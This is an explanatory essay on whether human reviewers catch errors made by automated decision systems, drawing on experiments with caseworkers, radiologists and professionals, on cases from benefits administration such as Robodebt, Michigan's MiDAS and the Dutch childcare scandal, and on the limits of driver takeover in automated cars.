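One solution is to hide test cases among real ones. Airport security systems insert images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans and tell screeners whether they spotted them, and the EDPS recommends this approach for keeping overseers alert. A benefits agency could add invented claims with known mistakes to caseworkers' queues. If a caseworker caught 24 out of 40, the best estimate of the catch rate would be 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 45% and 75%. The agency would learn more by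 combining results from many caseworkers, and would have to ensure that no real claimant waited longer because of the test.

Langer and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are expensive, may not apply to other workplaces, and might need repeating after every software update or change of staff. Some questions, such as whether a decision is fair, also have no agreed correct answer. They suggest starting with a checklist and running experiments if the results are unclear. That would save money, but an office with a working stop button and well-documented training could clearly pass the checklist without ever testing whether its reviewers notice errors. For benefit refusals, it would be safer to require at least a small test every time.

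Supporters of testing still have to decide what happens if the overseers fail and better training doesn't help. Under Green's scheme, the agency could not use the software with those overseers. Google's approach might allow the software to run without them if it made fewer mistakes than the existing process. Gaube and colleagues leave the question open. A benefits agency can go back to having caseworkers decide without the software, but a company whose taxis have no steering wheel cannot put a driver back in them.

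## Do human reviewers catch the machine's errors? Evidence from experiments

Whether reviewers reduce mistakes depends on how often the software is wrong (*e*), what share of its errors they correct (*c*) and what share of its correct decisions they wrongly change (*f*). Researchers have studied all three in experiments, including some with benefits caseworkers.

### When review helps

The error rate after review is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*, where the first term is the errors that reviewers leave in place and the second is the errors they add.

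An override counts towards *c* only if the new answer is right. A caseworker who notices a wrong income figure and replaces it with another wrong one has not caught the error in this sense.

The table assumes that reviewers catch 50% of errors and wrongly override 2% of correct decisions.

| Software's error rate | Errors left | Errors added | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 1.8% | 6.8% |
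| 2% | 1% | 1.96% | 2.96% |
| 0.5% | 0.25% | 1.99% | 2.24% |

These reviewers cut the error rate of the weakest system by about a third, but raise that of the system with a 2% error rate by almost half. They break even when *ec* = (1 − *e*)*f*, or *e* = *f*/(*c* + *f*), which is about 3.8% here. If the software were perfect, the reviewers would still cause a final error rate of 2%.

More accurate software therefore makes the reviewers' job harder. If the software errs 2% of the time and reviewers catch half of its errors, they reduce the total number of errors only if they wrongly override fewer than about one in 100 correct decisions. At an error rate of 0.5%, the limit is about one in 400.

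Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search cluttered images for a target. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. If *c* fell from 50% to 30%, the break-even point would rise from 3.8% to 6.25%.

Counting all errors equally can mislead when caseworkers review only refusals. Correcting a wrong refusal restores an eligible person's income, while overturning a correct one pays someone who does not qualify. In the 2% row, review still does more good than harm if a wrong refusal is at least twice as bad as a wrong grant. Many people would accept that weighting for subsistence benefits, so there can still be a case for having a person check refusals even when the software is very accurate.

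### Reviewers with nothing to check against

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people, most of them students, to predict how American school pupils had ranked in a maths test. Participants saw 20 profiles, each with nine facts such as the pupil's favourite subject and family background. They also received a recommendation from a statistical model or another person, and knew that both sources were typically off by 15 to 20 percentile points. One group had to accept the recommendation, and the other could change it.

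Reviewers who could change the recommendations did so 63% of the time, and their predictions were slightly less accurate, off by 18.0 points on average compared with 17.4 for the group that had no choice. They adjusted 64% of the recommendations with smaller errors but only 60% of those that were at least 26 points off, and they made smaller changes to the worst ones. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the reviewers failed to act as an "emergency brake".

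The loss of accuracy was small, and the participants had little chance of doing better. They had the same nine facts as the model, so they could not tell when a pupil with an unpromising profile had done brilliantly, and they never learned whether their changes had helped. A caseworker who phones the warehouse worker and asks for the final payslip has evidence that the software lacked. The experiment is therefore good evidence against review in which caseworkers only recheck the software's data, but it provides little evidence about caseworkers who make independent enquiries.

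### Whether the person or the machine is better at the task

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results spread) better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a caseworker does under prior approval.

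The averages hide a large difference between cases where people were better than the AI and cases where the AI was better. Where people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's own. Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants did several tasks with an AI that was equally accurate on each.

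| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% correct | 69% correct |
| Identifying birds | 73% correct | 81% correct | 90% correct |

The AI's error rate was 27% in both experiments. People cut it to 10% in the bird task and raised it to 31% in the hotel review task, so an agency can't tell from the software's error rate alone whether human review will help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own opinion. If so, experienced caseworkers would make the best reviewers, and an agency that replaced them with cheaper staff after buying the software could lose most of the benefit of review.

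The pattern has held since the arrival of generative AI, which produces text or images. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 mostly newer papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. An agency that tests its caseworkers with and without software, as most of these researchers did with their participants, may see a real improvement and never learn that the software alone would have done better.

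That discovery would not always be decisive. Where the law requires a person to decide, the useful comparison is between caseworkers with and without software, and on that comparison the evidence for using software is fairly strong.

### Benefits caseworkers and language models

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for benefits such as SNAP but do not decide claims. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP's rules. The 31 who worked without help got 49% right. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers chose in advance which suggestions would be wrong, so the chatbot was right 53% of the time for some caseworkers and always right for others.

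Caseworkers using the best chatbots, which were right at least 96% of the time, scored 76%. This was far better than working alone, but they would have scored at least 96% by accepting every suggestion. With the worst chatbots, which were right 53% to 73% of the time, caseworkers scored 57%.

On the 35 questions for which at least some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, caseworkers without a chatbot were right 38% of the time. A correct suggestion raised this to 73%, and a wrong one cut it to 18.5%. On the easy questions, wrong suggestions reduced accuracy from 75% to about 30%, so many caseworkers got questions wrong that they would otherwise have got right.

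If we treat the chatbot's suggestions as a machine's decisions, we can roughly estimate both rates in the formula. Caseworkers corrected about 18.5% of the wrong suggestions and replaced about 27% of the correct ones with wrong answers. At those rates, their review would reduce errors only if the chatbot was wrong on more than about 59% of the questions. The test was harsh because most of the 35 questions were hard and the researchers had asked caseworkers not to look anything up. In an office, they could consult the policy manual, which should improve both rates.

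These caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its real accuracy, and they followed its suggestions about equally often whatever its quality. Years of experience made little difference. An agency that improves its software therefore can't assume that staff will notice and override it less often.

Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, tested an AI tool with eight Colorado officials who decide unemployment benefit claims. When someone applies after leaving a job, the official often has to send follow-up questions to the worker or the employer. The officials drafted such questions for past claims, using the tool in some weeks and working alone in others. The tool suggested topics and drafted questions, which the officials could edit. Six senior staff then compared the sets of questions without knowing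 how each had been written.

The tool saved an average of four seconds per claim, which could easily be chance, and the senior staff had no clear preference between the two kinds of draft. All eight officials still rated the tool useful. On simple claims it helped them confirm quickly that there was little to ask, but on complicated ones they spent the time they had saved on editing its draft. Two officials may have benefited more than the average shows. They said the tool often suggested topics they would have missed, and their drafts improved enough to catch up with their colleagues'. If a larger trial confirmed this, AI could make a claimant's chances depend less on which official gets the file.

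### Reviewers' own preferences

Lawmakers also want human oversight to prevent discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some decided alone, some had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the advice might lead them to discriminate.

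The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. The fair AI removed this preference, and the generic AI turned it into a preference for men. The generic AI also led the professionals to discriminate against Italians, while the fair one did not reduce bias over nationality.

Participants did not follow either system blindly. Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always taking the advice. Their own stated preferences affected their choices as much with AI as without it. In the formula's terms, they overrode the AI often but caught little of the discrimination. In its summary of the results, the EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate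 it.

In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of what was fair. A caseworker whose managers want to cut spending may feel the same pressure, and having the power to override will not remove it. Participants also asked for clearer guidance on when to override, which an agency could easily provide.

Three Dutch experiments published in 2023 found that people were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert, even when other evidence contradicted the advice. In the second, 904 participants assessed teachers and were more willing to accept advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from software or an expert. Researchers call this selective adherence. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not find it. They took part soon after a scandal over Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm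 in childcare benefits, which may have made them more careful. If so, their caution could fade as people forget the scandal.

### Radiologists with AI

Medicine provides some of the best evidence that people and AI can work well together, but AI's errors can also mislead doctors. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with ratings suggested by AI. When the ratings were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience.

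In normal use, however, a good system may be right often enough to outweigh this effect. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published results in *The Lancet* from a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common, though this difference could be due to chance. The AI helped decide which scans needed a second reader, and earlier results showed a 44% cut in reading work. The trial shows that AI improved on the existing human process, but it cannot show how much the radiologists improved on the AI because it did not test AI alone.

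### Why an office may differ from an experiment

The Colorado trial suggests that reviewers may do better in experiments than in their daily work. When officials in the trial wrote questions without AI, senior staff preferred them to the questions the agency had originally sent, by 56% to 26%. Magesh and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: the volunteers were unusually skilled, they had no backlog to clear, or they took more care because they were in a trial. They also think the AI tool could be more useful during a recession, when the alternative is hurried work by new recruits.

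Other features of experiments make reviewers look worse than they might be at work. Participants usually can't phone anyone, ask for a document or consult a colleague. Many have no training in the task. Some are also inattentive. In the SNAP experiment, 37% of caseworkers failed a difficult attention check, but Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main results because caseworkers have many demands on their attention at work too.

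Experiments also end too soon to show what happens when someone reviews the same system for years. A caseworker may learn that the system always gets holiday pay wrong and catch that error every time, or may gradually forget how to work out an entitlement without it. Caseworkers may also stop using a chatbot, even if it performs well in a test. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that Los Angeles caseworkers tended to use one less as a 14-week pilot went on.

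Participants in an experiment also don't risk a reprimand for overriding the software, or see a claimant lose the rent money. Vaccaro and colleagues add that researchers choose which tasks to study, and these may not resemble how organisations use AI. The experiments support Green's doubt that people can reliably correct algorithms, but an agency cannot take its own values of *c* and *f* from them.

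### What improves review

Some experimental evidence supports having reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer, a method Green considers promising. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked participants to judge defendants in criminal cases and showed them a supposed AI's assessment before or after they gave their own. Wrong assessments reduced accuracy more when participants saw them before judging the defendants.

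A benefits agency could hide the system's recommendation to refuse a claim until the caseworker has entered a decision. This takes longer, because the caseworker has to work through the whole file, and it protects only against the influence of the recommendation. If the screen still wrongly shows last month's income as €1,350, the caseworker will probably refuse the claim anyway, so they also need the original payslip to check the figure.

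Explaining the AI's advice to people has had mixed results. In the 2024 analysis, explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI help improved people's performance more in experiments where the AI gave explanations, but they caution that those experiments differed in other ways too. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre experiment could see how much gender and nationality had contributed to each applicant's grade, and many still followed the discriminatory advice.

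An explanation is most likely to help if the reviewer can check it. A figure with its source shows the reviewer where to look, as it does in a refusal letter, while a list of weighted factors may only make a wrong answer more convincing. Gosciak and colleagues recommend that chatbots quote the policy manual word for word, and are testing whether this makes caseworkers more accurate. They are less hopeful about general warnings that a chatbot can be wrong, because these may also discourage people from following its correct suggestions.

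Giving reviewers fewer cases should also help. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites research suggesting that people rely too much on software when they are short of time or the task is complex. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They were happier when they concentrated on borderline marks or on the kinds of mistake the AI tended to make.

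The agency then has to decide which cases people should see, and software's own confidence is a poor guide. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers by topic, using eight versions of the instructions. GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time with each version. But a rule that sent a person every answer with a confidence score below 0.99 would have sent between 0.9% and 41% of the answers, depending on the version. At those rates, an agency with 100,000 claims would have to review anywhere from 900 to 41,000 of them.

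An agency that compares several versions and reviews the cases where they disagree also needs to check some cases at random. On 191 questions, all eight versions gave the same answer, but human coders had chosen a different one. Reviewing only the disagreements would have missed all of these questions.

Planting known errors among real cases might keep reviewers alert, since people seem to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. But it might also lead reviewers to override more correct decisions. Suppose planted errors raised the share of mistakes that reviewers catch from 30% to 50%, but also doubled the share of correct decisions they override from 2% to 4%. The break-even point, the machine error rate above which review corrects more mistakes than it adds, would rise from 6.25% to about 7.4%, so review would be worth doing for fewer systems. An agency that plants errors should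 therefore measure both rates.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research finding that holding reviewers accountable can also reduce automation bias. Having to justify overrides can deter caseworkers from making them, so caseworkers should have to justify every decision, including refusals the software recommended.

A more radical change is to stop having people check work the machine does better. In their 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this too may reflect other differences between the experiments. For the warehouse worker's claim, the software could do the arithmetic without the caseworker checking it, and the caseworker could find out whether the extra €300 was holiday pay.

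## What human review did in working benefits systems

In an experiment, the reviewer starts with a case on the screen, but in a benefits agency managers first decide whether a person will see the case, what that person may change and which rules they must apply. Several agencies made these choices badly. Some of their systems also had faults that even an excellent reviewer could not have fixed, because the rules were wrong or the records lacked the information needed to decide the case.

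### How Robodebt turned annual income into debts

Australia's welfare agency had long compared the income people declared with what employers reported to the tax office. It used to send the most suspicious mismatches, about 20,000 files a year, to compliance officers, according to the Royal Commission report quoted by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023). In 2015 the agency began piloting a scheme, now known as Robodebt, that asked people to explain the mismatches themselves. It moved the process online in September 2016.

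If someone did not supply information that the agency accepted, the software spread their reported income evenly over the fortnights in which they had supposedly earned it, and calculated a debt. Staff had used averages before, but only in limited circumstances and often with the person's agreement. According to another passage from the report, reprinted by Self-Employed Australia, the agency now wanted to reduce human involvement on its side, and preferably eliminate it.

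In an example with simplified rules, a person earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of a tax year, or A$26,000 in all. They then lose the job and receive a benefit of A$550 a fortnight for the other 13. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar above A$150 that they earn in the same fortnight. They earn nothing while on the benefit, so every payment is correct.

The software spreads the A$26,000 over 26 fortnights, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight. Someone with that income should lose half of A$850, or A$425, from each payment. Over 13 fortnights, the software calculates a debt of A$5,525 that the claimant does not owe.

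A reviewer who repeated the calculation would get the same answer, because the annual total and the arithmetic are right. Only the payslips show when the claimant earned the money. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, points out in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that averaging assumes stable earnings throughout the year. Students' earnings are especially unlikely to be stable, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

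Removing staff checks did real damage, because an officer with time to obtain payslips could have prevented many false debts. But the averaging was also unlawful, and would have been even if an officer had done it by hand. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* recounts that the Department of Social Services received advice in November 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging "did not accord with legislation".

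Appeals didn't stop the scheme either. Tribunals repeatedly rejected the use of averaging, yet it continued until 2019, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Each ruling settled one person's case, and the agency went on averaging other people's income. The agency began about 220,000 reviews under the first online version and more than 900,000 under later versions, according to figures in the Australian Government's response to the Royal Commission. Robodebt fits Huq's warning that correcting cases one by one can delay a general fix.

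Robodebt raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. In its 2023 report, the commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", words Albanese quotes in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

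In 2020 the government agreed to repay A$751 million that it had collected unlawfully, plus A$112 million in interest, according to a timeline in The Conversation. The Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. RNZ (2025) put the total cost of repayments and compensation at A$2.4 billion.

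### Michigan's fraud findings, with and without staff

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to find fraud in unemployment insurance. It looked for conflicts between claims and wage records, then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that the person had stopped using after finding work. If the claimant did not give a satisfactory answer, the system could find them guilty of fraud without any staff looking at the case. The state could then demand the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times that amount.

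The often-quoted 93% error rate comes from a review of only some of these decisions. The state re-examined 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*. A larger review followed in 2017, covering 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) separates the cases that the computer decided alone from those it passed to an investigator.

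| Who made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| An investigator, after the computer raised the case | 22,589 | 44% |

The 44% figure for cases involving staff is therefore right, but it is fairer to compare it with 85% than with 93%, because the 44% and 85% figures come from the same review. The difference is still large, but it doesn't prove that the investigators halved the number of mistakes. The agency did not assign cases at random, and those it sent to investigators may have been stronger from the start.

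In most reversed cases, claimants had still received more money than they were entitled to, but they had not intended to defraud anyone. Software can find an overpayment by comparing wage records, but those records provide little evidence of whether a claimant lied or misunderstood a form, which an investigator can at least ask about.

Still, investigators got a striking number of cases wrong. By May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reviewed 14,454 of the cases involving staff and reversed 6,872. It published its reasons that month in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The last column of this table is an assessment of what a careful investigator could have done at the time.

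| Reason for the reversal | Share of reversals | Could the investigator have prevented the mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter | 72% | Only by departing from the agency's practice and getting weekly figures |
| The claimant supplied new information when contacted | 15% | Often, by reaching the claimant sooner |
| Information arrived after the decision | 7.5% | Only by waiting, or by reopening the case |
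| There had been no overpayment | 5% | Probably, by checking the calculation |
| The state's hearings office sent the case back | 0.5% | Unclear |

The main fault was averaging a quarter's earnings across its weeks, which was Robodebt's mistake on a smaller scale. Averaging makes someone who earned $6,500 in the first half of a 13-week quarter appear to have earned $500 every week, including the weeks when they were out of work and claiming benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. Without the averaging cases, the agency would have reversed about 1,900 of the 14,454 findings, or 13%. This figure roughly measures the mistakes that had other causes, many of which an investigator could have prevented.

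In August 2015, Michigan stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone. The agency began refunding more than $20.8 million after its 2017 review. A group of wrongly accused people later won a $20 million settlement. They had waited nearly nine years for it, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

Staff now have to review every accusation of fraud, but Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021) reported that complaints continued. One woman said she had been cleared of fraud, yet the state was taking nearly $300 from her benefits every two weeks to recover the old debt. For review to help much in a case like hers, someone must also stop the collection.

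### Harsh rules in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to score each childcare benefit claim, and officials examined those with high scores. The officials did not learn why a claim had scored highly, so they found it hard to tell a good reason for suspicion from a bad one.

Nationality was one of the bad reasons for flagging people, as the model treated not being Dutch as a sign of risk. Amnesty International found that the model learned from experience without meaningful human oversight, so it kept flagging non-Dutch people more often. If officials check foreign parents most closely, they will find most of the parents' mistakes in that group, and a model that learns from those results will flag more foreign parents for checks.

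Staff then applied an all-or-nothing rule, even to small mistakes. A parent who received €12,000 for a year of childcare but could not prove paying €300 of their own share might have to repay the full €12,000. Until October 2019, the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted this reading of the law, so parents could lose an appeal even if they showed that the result was disproportionate.

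Better review could have solved part of this problem. Officials who knew why the model had flagged a claim could have ignored the parent's nationality, and a second check on a random sample of unflagged claims would have exposed the bias. But an official who found a real gap in the paperwork had little room to be lenient while the authority and the court both insisted on full repayment.

The Dutch government has since recognised tens of thousands of parents as victims. Staff also investigated groups of parents they had selected themselves, so that number is not a count of the model's errors. Amnesty International describes families who fell into debt, lost their homes or broke apart. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

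### Why Polish job centres rarely changed the result

Polish clerks had more formal power than Dutch clerks. From 2014, software in Poland's job centres used unemployed people's answers to 24 questions to recommend one of three groups, called profiles, for each person, and a clerk made the final choice. People in the second profile could apply for the widest range of help, including training and subsidised work. Those in the third, many of whom were ill or disabled, did not have to look for work but had no right to the regular programmes.

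Clerks in Polish job centres seldom changed the software's results. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that they changed just under 1% in early figures. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) gives a figure of less than 4%, so the lower rate may hold only for the first period. Both rates are low for software that many staff disliked. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres considered the profiles useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed.

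AlgorithmWatch found that most clerks had too little time to consider each result and feared trouble with supervisors if somebody later questioned their decision. The software also made it easier to accept a bad recommendation than to reject it, because clerks had to write a justification only when they disagreed. Requiring a reason for every profile might not have helped much, because many clerks had so little time that they would probably have pasted in a standard sentence.

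Low override rates can understate how much the clerks decided. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) describes staff who worked around the software without openly correcting it. A clerk who thought someone needed training could choose answers that led to the second profile. The records would then show that the clerk agreed with the computer, even though the clerk had in effect made the decision.

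Practice also varied between offices. According to HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), many clerks treated the computer's answer as final, some used it as one part of a wider assessment, and others adjusted the profile to match what the job seeker wanted. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same software, attributes the quality of oversight to the reviewer's own thinking and to policy, organisation, professional skills and technology.

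Nobody can say how many profiles were wrong, because the software did not measure anything that could be checked. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur obtained internal documents showing that the ministry had tuned the formula to put 20% of people in the first profile, 60% in the second and 20% in the third. The ministry later changed the target to 15%, 70% and 15%. It expected the change to affect hundreds of thousands of people, but had not analysed what help they needed or how likely they were to find work.

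A clerk could move one person into a better profile but could not create another training place. The shortage of help was a political problem, but the formula made it look like a matter of assessing each job seeker.

Unemployed people had no right to challenge their profile either. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018, but only because a minister, rather than parliament, had specified which personal data it used. The government abolished profiling in June 2019 (Flaszyńska, *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej*). The hidden targets could have stayed if parliament had passed the list of data into law.

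### Call screeners who looked past a wrong score

The best evidence that staff can correct a machine's errors in practice comes from child welfare, where officials face pressures similar to those in benefits offices. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them software that scored each report from 1 to 20. It also flagged the highest-risk reports, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to leave those uninvestigated.

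The county later found that a technical fault had given the software wrong information, such as zeros where a family had a history with public services. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova could therefore compare the scores staff saw with the scores they should have seen. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* covers 11,802 reports on which staff had a real choice.

Staff were fairly good at noticing when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the rest. Of the reports they investigated in this range, more than half of those with underestimated scores led the county to open a case for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

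Staff were less good at resisting false alarms. They investigated 57% of the reports that were flagged by mistake, compared with 66% of all flagged reports. The lower rate for mistaken flags is in the right direction, but a family with a mistaken flag was still more likely than not to face an investigation.

Unlike the people in many experiments, these staff had heard the call and could look up family history in the county's records that the software had missed. They had also done the job before the software was introduced, so they knew how to read those records without a score. An agency that hires new staff after automating, and shows them only the score, should not expect the same results.

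The study is limited because the recalculated score is also a prediction and can be wrong. Some of the differences also arose because information about a family changed after the call, not because of the fault. Staff corrected many individual cases, but these corrections did not by themselves reveal the fault. The software showed staff a score without the facts behind it, so they could not easily see that the same piece of information was repeatedly missing.

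### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built software called Smart Check to find errors in applications for social assistance, and wanted to avoid a repeat of the childcare scandal. The software scored each application using 15 pieces of information, none of them nationality or gender. It sent applications with a high enough score to an investigator but could not refuse anyone itself. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the results.

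Human review gave applicants only limited protection here because the review itself could harm them. An investigator could demand bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit their home. Someone the software wrongly flagged might go through a frightening few weeks even if they received the full benefit in the end.

The city first ran the software on past applications, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged. Engineers then gave different weights to the cases the software had learned from, and most of this bias disappeared.

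The bias returned in the opposite direction when the city used the software on real applications from June to August 2023. The software wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. It was supposed to produce fewer investigations and find more genuine problems, but the number of investigations rose, and investigators were about as likely to find a problem as before. The city shelved the project that November.

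There were extra investigations partly because more than half of the cases in the training data were marked as worth investigating, while staff had normally flagged only about 7% of the people they checked. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could have fixed this by raising the score needed for a flag, but that the new bias would have been harder to explain.

The investigators could hardly have discovered the bias themselves, because each saw only a few flagged applications and none that the software had let through. The city found it by comparing totals for different groups, which it could do because it had decided in advance what to measure and had run a pilot before committing to the system. This is close to Green's institutional oversight, and it kept a bad system from becoming permanent. But a council of welfare recipients had sharply criticised the project, and listening to them might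 have spared some applicants the pilot.

### New rules and old software in Australia and the United States

A benefits system can also go wrong when its software isn't updated after the law changes. In August 2025 Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that the government had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 job seekers between April 2022 and July 2024. Parliament had changed the law in 2022 to let officials choose whether to cancel payments when someone failed to meet their obligations, but the software continued to cancel them automatically.

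Unlike in Robodebt, a reviewer could have prevented these mistakes by doing what the law already required. An official who considered each person's circumstances might have found that someone had missed an appointment because they were in hospital. The law entitled job seekers to human judgment, but the process had no step where a person could exercise it.

American states made a comparable mistake with Medicaid. They have to check each family member's eligibility separately, because children can qualify when their parents earn too much. In 2023 federal officials found that software in about 30 states was checking whole households instead. Children lost coverage when a parent failed to return a form, even if the state already had enough information to renew the child. States had to restore coverage to nearly 500,000 people. Caseworkers had no reason to look at these files, since the software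 classified them as ordinary cases of missing paperwork.

States are about to depend much more on such checks. A federal law passed in 2025 requires them, by January 2027, to verify that many adults on Medicaid work or do other approved activities for at least 80 hours a month, unless they are exempt. States should use data they can already obtain before they ask people for proof. But employers generally report wages to states by the quarter, and a quarterly total cannot show how many hours someone worked in a given month. States could repeat MiDAS's mistake if they treat an average as proof that someone did not work enough. The grant-only rule would be safer here because it lets states use wage data to confirm that people qualify but never to rule them out.

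The same law gives states a financial reason to change how they review SNAP claims. From October 2027, a state whose payment error rate is 6% or more will generally have to pay between 5% and 15% of the cost of its residents' food benefits. The rate counts households that receive too much or too little, but not those that the state wrongly turns away, which federal officials measure separately. A state could therefore lower its rate by telling caseworkers to demand more documents from anyone whose income is uncertain, though some eligible people would then give up or miss the deadline.

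## Can a driver take over an automated car in time?

A caseworker can put a difficult file aside until tomorrow, but a driver may have only two or three seconds to notice and correct an automated car's mistake. Whether that is long enough depends largely on how closely the driver was already paying attention, which automation makes harder to do.

### The ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who supervise automatic industrial plants. Engineers automate a process because a machine can control it better than a person, but they then ask a person to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. That person gets little practice at running the process, and has to step in when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation.

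Attention fades much sooner than skill. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch for more than about half an hour when very little is happening. Supervisors also lose track of what the process is doing. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A driver who looks up from a film has a few seconds to work out where the other cars are and how fast they are moving.

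Pooled results from 18 experiments, in fields such as aviation and process control, support much of this. As researchers automated more of a task, people and machines together did better in normal operation. But when the automation failed, people did worse at taking over, and they generally knew less about what was going on. The harm was most likely once the machine chose actions as well as analysing information, and a car that steers and brakes for itself is well past that point. Some experiments, though, found no trade-off between normal performance and taking over after a failure.

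There is less evidence that drivers lose their skills. In a 1958 experiment by Ammons and colleagues, people learned to keep a model plane level and pointing straight ahead. After one or two years away, they performed worse but recovered in about 15 minutes. Such a quick recovery is reassuring for someone who drives an ordinary car again after months of automation, but it doesn't help someone who needs the skill immediately.

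Bainbridge did not think training would be enough in every case. A process that can fail within a few seconds and without warning needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

### Watching constantly or returning on request

The driver of a level 2 car has to watch the road constantly and may get no warning that something is wrong. If the car is heading for a barrier, the driver has to notice, decide that the car isn't going to turn, and then steer.

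A level 3 car signals the driver to take over. The signal makes it obvious that there is a problem, but the driver may be holding a phone and have no idea what is happening outside. The signal also comes only if the system detects that the driver is needed. If the system misclassifies a stationary lorry as a bridge, the signal may never come, and a driver who is reading, as level 3 allows, will have no reason to look up.

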